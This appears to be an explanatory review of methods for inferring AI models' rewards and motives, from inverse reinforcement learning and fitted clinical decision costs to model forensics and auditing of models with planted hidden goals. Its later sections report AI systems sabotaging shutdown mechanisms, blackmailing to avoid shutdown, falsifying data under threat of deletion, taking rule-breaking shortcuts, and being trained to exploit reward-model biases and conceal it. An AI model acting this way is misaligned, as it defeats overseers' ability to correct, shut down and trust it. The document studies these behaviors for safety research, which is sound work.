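Devaluation changes what an existing agent's actions are worth. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers can instead run a reward-transfer test, in which they infer a reward function from an agent's behavior, train a new agent on it, and compare that agent with one trained on the true reward. The test is most informative in a changed environment, because many different rewards can explain the same behavior in the original one. For example, if a robot always turns left to reach an exit, a reward for turning left and a reward for reaching the exit fit its behavior equally well. If the exit moves to the right, only a new agent trained to reach the exit will find it.

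Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018 in order to recover rewards that transfer in this way. The method trains a reward function r together with a learner that imitates an expert. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give its central formula as

D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π),

where π is the probability that the learner would take a given action and D is the estimated probability that the action came from the expert. If exp(r) is 0.6 and the learner takes the action 20% of the time, D is 0.75. The method then trains the learner to take the action more often. Once the learner does so 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the formula can no longer tell the two apart.

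Joselowitz and colleagues ran a reward-transfer test on two small Pythia models they had trained to avoid toxic text. The true reward came from a toxicity classifier. The rewards they recovered separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. They also tested the recovered rewards by training models with them. The table shows how likely those models were to produce toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

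| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against toxicity | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered from a poorly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

In the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model is a weaker test because the true reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, leaving little effect for the recovered reward to reproduce. In both cases, the recovered reward was fitted to pairs of toxic and non-toxic outputs, so it would probably measure toxicity even if the trained model had also learned to pursue something else, such as blandness.

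Joselowitz and colleagues also recovered rewards that classified text about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their needs. That is reasonable if the goal is to train with the reward, but it doesn't help determine which reward describes the model.

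In *The Alignment Auditor*, which shares several authors with the earlier study, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one. They divided their data into five rounds, updated the distribution after each, and then trained a model on the average reward. With the reward from the first round, the model suppressed toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly, and it ended up more toxic than a model trained on the true reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. With rewards from later rounds, the text stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

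Predictive accuracy may not reveal this kind of problem. In a separate comparison, Bou and colleagues found that fitting the reward in five rounds instead of one gave similar accuracy but left far fewer plausible rewards. That reduction is weaker evidence than the retraining result, because estimates usually become more certain as data accumulate, even if every reward under consideration is wrong. Bou and colleagues considered only weighted sums of fixed features as rewards.

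### When a well-fitting reward trains a poor agent

Sapora and colleagues found a clearer gap between how well a reward fits recorded behavior and how well agents trained on it perform. They had a language model write reward functions as code, using recordings of experts doing tasks. In simulated maze tasks, the recovered rewards always scored the experts' successful states above the other states in held-out recordings. New agents trained on most of these rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in a task that involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the recovered reward succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

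The recovered reward may have been wrong in situations that the recordings didn't cover, or it may have been right but hard to learn from. Sapora and colleagues saw the learning problem in a task with two doors, where agents got stuck until the reward included credit for partial progress. A recovered reward can also look better than the true one because it is easier to learn from. In a task that involved picking up an object, agents succeeded 26% of the time with the recovered reward and 21% with the true one.

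To find out why an agent failed, researchers could use the recovered reward to score both the expert's run and the failed agent's. If the expert's run scores higher, the reward may be right and the agent may just not have found the solution. If the failed run scores higher, the reward is wrong.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) inferred rewards from answers GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and children. These rewards ranked a GPT-5.1 answer above another model's answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the researchers used the rewards to pick the best of 16 answers by the other model, the chosen answer beat a random one in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. A reward that can tell two models apart may rely on features that hardly vary among one model's answers.

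Using the rewards for training worked better. A model first trained to imitate GPT-5.1's answers beat its original version in 79% of decided comparisons, and further training with the inferred rewards raised this to 86%. But Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the rewards during training, so the improvement doesn't confirm the rewards they first inferred.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

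Researchers can also swap the objective without retraining a model, by changing the one stated in the prompt. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models read descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and of crying infants who might have colic. The researchers asked each model how likely the condition was and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

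They needed both answers because a decision alone is ambiguous. A model that rules out heart disease may think the disease is unlikely, or it may think the disease is fairly likely but consider a false alarm worse than a missed case. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed case costs M and deferring costs D. If the model thinks the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

- (1 − p)F for diagnosing the illness,
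- pM for ruling it out,
- D for deferring.

Yamin and colleagues used the logit rule, with expected costs in place of scores, to find the costs that best explained each model's decisions. Only the ratios of the costs, such as M/F, matter.

If deferral isn't an option, the model should diagnose the illness when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If the penalty for a missed case is three times the penalty for a false alarm, this threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If the penalties are equal, it is 0.5. Changing the ratio from 3:1 to 1:1 should therefore reverse the decision for every patient with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, and for nobody else. If a false alarm has a penalty of 1, diagnosing the illness in a patient with a probability of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.6 under both ratios. Ruling it out has an expected penalty of 1.2 under the 3:1 ratio but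 only 0.4 under the 1:1 ratio, so the model should switch from diagnosing the illness to ruling it out.

This interventional prediction is unusually precise because it specifies which decisions should stay the same as well as which should change. If a model told to use equal costs also stopped diagnosing patients with a probability of 0.8, the new costs couldn't explain that change. Allowing deferral adds another threshold. With a 3:1 ratio and a deferral cost of 0.5, the model should defer whenever the probability is between about 0.17 and 0.5.

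### How well the fitted costs describe the decisions

Yamin and colleagues measured how often a model chose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The first four columns of figures use costs fitted to the model's decisions under each kind of prompt, and the last two use costs the model stated.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt states new costs | Prompt gives model's own probability | Prompt gives true probability | Named in general | Named for each patient |
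|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 54.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 41.2% | 32.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, the fitted costs account for 61% to 82% of decisions. Picking among the three options at random would match a third of them, but a fairer baseline would be how often the model made its most common decision. Some models deferred almost every time on some problems, and a deferral cost near zero fits such a record almost perfectly, whatever the model believes about its patients. Yamin and colleagues also fitted the costs to the same decisions that they scored, which gave the costs an advantage.

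The costs that models named did much worse at matching their decisions, and in three cases matched fewer than random picking would. Every model rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often can't accurately describe the costs behind their decisions. However, their prompts asked what the costs "should be", so the models may have been recommending a policy rather than describing their own. The result still matters to a hospital that relies on a model's stated policy, because the model doesn't follow it.

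### Forecasting the effect of a new objective

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use and fitted the costs again. The fitted ratios usually moved toward the stated ones, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way.

They also predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost. They simulated a perfectly rational decision maker with the model's own probabilities, first using the costs fitted before the prompt and then using the stated costs. They scored both sets of decisions by the stated costs and by which patients were really ill. If the total cost fell from 200 to 150, for example, the predicted reduction was 25%. For prompts that supplied the correct probabilities, they replaced the model's probabilities with the correct ones and kept its fitted costs. The table shows how closely the predicted reductions matched the actual ones.

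| What the prompt supplied | Costs used in the prediction | Correlation with actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| New costs | Stated in the prompt | 0.56 |
| New costs | Fitted again after the prompt | 0.91 |
| Correct probabilities | Fitted before the prompt | −0.26 |
| Correct probabilities | Fitted again after the prompt | 0.75 |

Yamin and colleagues could calculate the correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 only after seeing the decisions the models made after the prompt. They fit new costs to those decisions, then used the costs to reproduce the benefit of the same decisions. The high correlations show that a change in costs summarizes what happened well, but nobody could have used them to predict it.

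The 0.56 correlation does measure a forecast, and it is evidence that the costs fitted beforehand carry some information about how a model will respond. But a correlation doesn't test whether the predicted size of the effect is right, since predictions that were always double the actual change would still correlate perfectly with it. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the success. A model whose earlier decisions produced large losses by the new standard has more room to improve, so those losses alone might predict the improvement. Comparing that forecast with the one based on the fitted costs would show how much the fitted costs add.

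The figure of −0.26 means the prediction failed. If a model's costs had stayed the same, correct probabilities should have helped most where the model's own probabilities had done the most harm. Instead, the models deferred less when a prompt contained a probability, even one the model had estimated earlier, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The fitted costs changed with the prompt, as in the Lucas critique.

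The wording of the ordinary prompt may be partly responsible. Yamin and colleagues counted a model as deferring if it answered "No" when they asked whether it could make a decision. A model might answer "No" because the description seems to leave out important information, such as a test result, and a probability might seem to fill that gap. The model could then appear to place a low penalty on deferring when it is only answering the question literally.

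Stating costs also shifted Llama's probability estimates, even though the cost of a mistake has no bearing on whether a patient is ill. The estimates typically moved by 0.22 when the prompt mentioned costs, compared with 0.10 when the researchers merely asked again. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the shifts were 0.11 and 0.09. Yamin and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used the altered probabilities, but Llama's changed decisions may still partly reflect changed beliefs.

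Even if a model responded perfectly to new costs, the result would partly reflect obedience. If the model applied a 10:1 cost ratio as readily as a 1:1 ratio, the costs fitted beforehand would describe only what it does without instructions. They would still help predict its decisions in a clinic that gives it none, but they would be poor evidence of a goal that it would pursue against its instructions.

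A swap can still reveal an error when the original fit is good. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the reported probabilities made little difference to the fitted weights for each kind of mistake, but a consistent error could make a large one. Suppose a model weighs missed illnesses and false alarms equally but always reports half the probability that it acts on. It diagnoses illness when its real estimate is above 0.5, so the threshold appears to be 0.25. A researcher would infer that the model weighs missed illnesses three times as heavily as false alarms, and this 3:1 ratio would fit every decision. If the researcher then told the model to use a 1:1 ratio, the patients with reported probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 should change from ill to healthy, but none would, because the model was already using that ratio. To check that the model hadn't simply ignored the prompt,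 the researcher could also tell it to use a 3:1 ratio. The model would then start diagnosing patients with reported probabilities as low as 0.125, even though the researcher had inferred that it was already using 3:1.

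## Changing the situation to test a suspected motive

A tester who swaps a model's stated costs already has a particular objective in mind, but investigators looking into an AI agent's worrying behavior may not know what it was aiming at, or whether it was aiming at anything. Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has deleted its own monitoring code. Requiring human approval for deletions would probably prevent a repeat if the agent was only trying to make the program faster, but an agent trying to escape monitoring might look for a way around that rule too.

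Model forensics is the work of finding out why a model behaved in a worrying way. *Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a two-step method and applies it to six such cases. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and list motives that could explain its behavior. They then predict what the model would do under each motive if one feature of the prompt or environment changed, make that change, rerun the model many times and compare the results. Because a chain of thought can misrepresent what drives a model, investigators use it only to suggest motives and test those motives with experiments. There is no known right answer to check against, so they rely on independent experiments that support the same conclusion.

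A motive here is a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. This is close to Dennett's idea of a desire, and it doesn't require the model to feel anything.

### Shortcuts by Kimi K2 Thinking

In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, had to add a type checker to a software library and then commit a small change of its own. A type checker looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data, and this one had to run whenever someone committed a change. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked Kimi's change. In 13% of runs, instead of fixing the errors, Kimi used a workaround that broke its instructions.

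In its chain of thought, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggests that it was avoiding effort. But it might instead have thought that it wasn't supposed to fix them. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use fewer workarounds as the number of errors falls, and its workaround rate did fall smoothly. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when asked about the situation in the third person, and it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi has a real disposition toward actions that take less effort.

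The smooth decline is better evidence than a single comparison would be, because fewer explanations predict it. Caution is one of them, since a careful programmer might fix five errors in someone else's library without asking but hesitate to rewrite half of it. Kimi's third-person advice counts against this explanation. Experimenters could test it further by leaving all the errors in place and giving Kimi a command that fixes them at once. Workarounds should then nearly disappear if Kimi was avoiding effort, but not if it was reluctant to change so much code.

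The investigators also wanted to know whether Kimi realized that the user would disapprove. If it did, it might try to hide what it had done. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing all the errors.

This null result is only weak evidence that Kimi meant no harm. Kimi may have recognized the choice as a test, or failed to see that a narrow review would hide anything. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal it, as people often are. If half of the models that knowingly broke the rules would still pass this test, passing it only halves the odds that Kimi knew it was breaking them.

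Such a test also needs many runs. At a workaround rate of 13%, 100 runs produce about 13 workarounds. If a model chose the narrow review in 30% of honest runs and 50% of dishonest ones, those 13 runs would contain six or seven narrow reviews instead of the four expected at the 30% rate, a difference that chance could easily produce. Running the same test on a model instructed to hide its workarounds would help. If even that model didn't choose the narrow review, the test couldn't detect concealment.

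### Resisting shutdown

Self-preservation is a more alarming motive than laziness. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials across 13 models and reports that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the mechanism.

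Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini had been told to allow the shutdown but didn't, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers suspected that this happened because two instructions conflicted and it was unclear which came first, solving the problems or allowing the shutdown. The table shows how often Gemini complied immediately.

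| What the researchers told Gemini | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than finishing the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Because even looking at a file before complying counted as a failure, the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown once the instructions were clear.

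Compliance with the clearer instructions doesn't show whether they removed a motive or only outweighed it. A model that valued its survival a little, and obedience more, would also comply once it knew what the user wanted. The threat of replacement doesn't settle the matter, because compliance was already at 100% and a weak wish to survive might not lower it. A more sensitive test would add the threat to the instructions that produced 84% compliance, where a weak motive could more easily lower the rate.

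The last row is better evidence because it keeps the shutdown but removes the conflict with the task, without adding the clarification. A model that resisted to survive should still resist, while one that resisted to finish the task should comply. Gemini complied in all of about 1,000 runs, which puts the true rate of resistance in that condition below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A wish to survive could still exist but be too weak to affect behavior there.

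The result does not rule out a different claim, that a model will protect itself when it needs to keep running to finish its task. This claim fits all five rows if the model also follows the user's priorities. Some safety researchers regard such behavior as the main danger, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Others reply that a model that gets its goal from instructions can also be instructed to put shutdown first. That solution requires models to follow the instruction reliably. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it, and the models it tested were, surprisingly, less likely to obey an instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

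### Blackmail

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), models working as agents in a simulated company could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of trials. Other researchers later tested Claude Opus 4.1 with and without an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing the instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

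The instruction clearly matters, but there are at least two possible reasons. It might give the model a motive by implying that it ought to protect its goals, or it might draw attention to a threat the model already wanted to avoid. In the second case, something else in a real company's emails could have the same effect. The instruction also can't be the whole explanation, because the model still resorted to blackmail in almost one run in five without it.

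An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by varying the instruction and the threat independently. If the instruction only draws attention to a threat, it should make little difference when there is no threat. If it encourages drastic action in general, it should also increase other kinds of harmful behavior. In a separate experiment, sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on blackmail. This counts against self-preservation as the cause, though a motive could affect a model's choice without appearing in those sentences.

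### When one edit changes several things

The main weakness of these experiments is that a prompt edit may change several things at once. Aditya and Gerson encountered this problem when they had Kimi K2.5 improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's documents, Kimi found a legal review revealing that the main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email, and Aditya and Gerson call this whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to 0%. The material therefore triggered the warnings, but it raised ethical, legal and financial concerns. Because the edit removed all three, the result doesn't show which of them motivated Kimi.

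They therefore removed one kind of concern at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and no other single edit had more than about a third of that effect. The rate fell to about 3% only when they combined several edits. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after they had removed several other concerns. Testing each feature separately can therefore miss a real cause, much as removing only one of two redundant attention heads can.

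Changing the email's recipient changed how often Kimi added a warning. It added one in 88% of runs when the email was going to the board, but in only 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. A model whose only goal was to expose wrongdoing should have warned the reporter and the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake matters. But a board differs from a reporter in other ways, such as having a right to see internal documents.

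An edit can also have a large effect for reasons unrelated to any motive. In another test, an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro summarized a budget in which deleting the agent was the cheapest option. With a prompt from a commercial browser assistant, it falsified the data in 59% of runs. Removing the threat of deletion lowered this to 3%, which by itself would strongly suggest self-preservation, but removing only the file-editing tool lowered it to 7%, and removing every tool raised it to 63%. Telling the agent that the user would check the spreadsheet later sometimes made it more likely to falsify the data, apparently by reminding it that it could edit the spreadsheet first.

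More careful experiments change less of the situation. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) keeps the agent, goal, tools and option to refuse the same across simulated mailboxes. In one version, the prompt includes the messages and a note naming a harmful action as the only way to protect the agent's goal. Another version omits the note, so the agent has to infer the action from the same facts. Even this small edit may do more than remove the need for inference, because the note could also suggest that someone expects the agent to take the action. The agent can also take a harmless action, which serves as a control. If an edit makes both actions more common, it may just have made the agent more active.

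### Varying twelve factors at once

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tests whether such effects hold beyond a single scenario. It varies 12 features of the situation across 11 simulated environments and 23 models, with 628,653 samples in total. In one environment, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert about AI. The paper calls such actions "unsanctioned" because they may have innocent explanations.

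They classed six factors as strategic, meaning that each should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. These were whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether the model was under threat, whether anyone would review its actions, whether the unsanctioned action would work, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, instructions about acting independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

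For each sample, they chose the value of every factor at random and independently of the others. They then fitted the logit formula with one term for each factor,

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))),

where b sets the base rate for a given model and environment, and each c depends on the value of one factor. Adding to the sum multiplies the odds. If a factor multiplies them by 1.5, for example, a rate of 10% becomes about 14%, and a rate of 50% becomes 60%. The formula has no terms for combinations of factors, so it would average out an effect like that of changing Myanmar to Sweden, which appeared only after other edits.

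Unsanctioned actions were so rare at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise the environments to produce them. Revising this way can create false evidence of a motive. Suppose someone rewrites a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. The wording may have worked by luck, and then almost any further change would have reduced the misbehavior. To lessen this problem, the researchers tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

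They measured how much of the explained variation came from strategic factors with

(A − B + C) / 2C,

where A, B and C are the improvements in fit from using only the strategic factors, only the others, and all 12. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the strategic share is 55%. Across the 17 models with enough data, the average was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The share did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It also depends on which factors the researchers chose, so a figure near 50% has no special meaning.

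The results for individual factors are more informative. Stated goals and goal conflicts each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by roughly 1.5. When these factors clearly affected a model in an environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions to avoid misaligned behavior and to consult people also had relatively large effects. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't choosing it for its consequences. But the prompts often conveyed this factor subtly, and the models may not have understood it.

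More capable models tended to respond more to goal conflict, and recent Claude models responded especially strongly. Much of the effect in these Claude models came from an environment in which a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may be a sensible response to a tense situation. These models also often remarked that they were in a test.

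UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* takes its results as support for the view that such behavior partly reflects genuine misalignment. It also acknowledges that a goal conflict might just make the opportunity to delete a message more noticeable, and it states that it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about motives. That caution seems right, because the study shows that goal conflicts affect behavior across many situations but doesn't test different accounts of the models' goals against each other.

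### CHIVE: testing explanations automatically

Investigating each behavior by hand takes a lot of work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system released in August 2026. CHIVE looks for unexpected behavior of any kind, most of which has little to do with goals. It works in four steps.

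1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior, which then stays fixed.
3. An investigator agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one experiment at a time. The target model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behavior occurs.
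4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns a whole number from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2, but Gemma usually put the top of the range at 9. The input names had misled it. Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, while with "upper" and "lower" the error rate was about 57%. Removing the surrounding program made little difference, so the investigator could rule it out as the cause.

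CHIVE also found cases where a chain of thought gave the wrong reason. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Each claim in the dataset concerns one edit, such as renaming the function's inputs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by no more than 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses the investigator thought worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues then kept only claims with a concrete mechanism, a result that held up when another agent redid the edit, and an edit that changed a single factor. The last two checks each removed about 10%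 of the remaining claims, so even a system designed to avoid confounded edits still makes some. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and balancing.

Despite the name, these experiments measure the effects of interventions, not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

### Reading activations to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; and a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. A predictor model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without a tool or after using one tool up to five times. The table gives the chance that the predictor rated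 a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence about Gemma | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model, for the unfiltered claims, and after extensive attempts to improve how the predictor used the tools.

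The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the feature as causing the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one example, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

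The tools could only read activations, because steering the model or editing its prompt would have come close to running the experiment. The result therefore isn't evidence against steering. No one knows how high a perfect predictor would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

Karvonen and colleagues call the evaluation a proxy, because anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly. Developers use these tools on harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something, for which a clean edit may not exist. Most of the behaviors in the dataset are also simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviors that researchers planted in models. Karvonen and colleagues still consider them useful but advise treating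 causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

Changing the situation can help test many reports about motives. If a tool indicates that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate, people may be reassured because they assume the model wouldn't have bypassed it otherwise. That assumption is a prediction about a different situation, and reading the activations hasn't tested it.

### Training models to predict their own responses

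Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Each model saw one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and answered "Yes" or "No". On claims from investigations left out of training, both improved substantially and predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversations. They also improved on conversations from a different source.

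A further test used hints, which the training had not covered. In one version, a user gave an opinion before asking who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's suggested answer. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. Each cell shows how often they said "Yes" when removing it would change their answer, followed by how often they said "Yes" when it wouldn't.

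| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always reported that the hint mattered, while the larger one usually reported that it didn't. Training improved both models' reports, but the larger model still missed most cases in which a hint had changed its answer.

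The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. Training the Qwen models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they described the effects of edits confidently but were often wrong.

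## Tests on models with planted goals

Nobody knows for certain why Kimi took shortcuts, so investigators could only compare different kinds of evidence about its motives. Researchers can check a claim against the right answer when they use a planted-goal model, which they train to have a known hidden goal or behavior. In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

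### A model trained to please reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit these biases, which was its hidden objective, and to conceal that it was doing so.

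The second stage of training left out five of the biases. The model still exploited these five, although it had only read about them and had not been trained to act on them. One would expect this from a model that aims to please reward models, but not from one that has only learned a list of separate habits.

Three of the four human teams identified the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior and searches of the training data. Human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had AI agents replay the game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.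 But searching that data reveals what someone taught the model, so success with it gives little guidance on how to judge claims based on the model's behavior or activations.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more biases, and it also came to exploit the five held-out biases more often. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers did not generalize to the held-out biases. Training on much the same material can therefore give one model something that deserves to be called an objective without giving it to another.

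They also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited different biases, for example when it added needless decimal places or recommended a movie. This suggests a shared mechanism, but in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text. If the feature drives the objective, weakening it should reduce all of these habits together and leave the rest of the model's behavior mostly unchanged.

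The replicated model disclosed less than the original. When Marks and colleagues had their model continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behavior, it revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples, compared with close to zero in the replication. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the replicated model also admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time when asked the paper's audit questions.

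### AuditBench

A method might succeed on one model with a planted goal by luck, or because it suits that model's training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety, praising only Anthropic researchers' work, and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B by training some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of these models disclosed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using examples of answers that didn't disclose it. This training worked better when it also included disclosures as examples of what to avoid.

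An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then chatted with each model, usually using one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, writing the user's next message, or answering from a given opening | 34.5% to 35.0% |
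| The same three, with a second model writing many varied inputs | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Nine wrong guesses are not penalized, so these rates measure how often the agent found the planted behavior rather than how often its claims were true.

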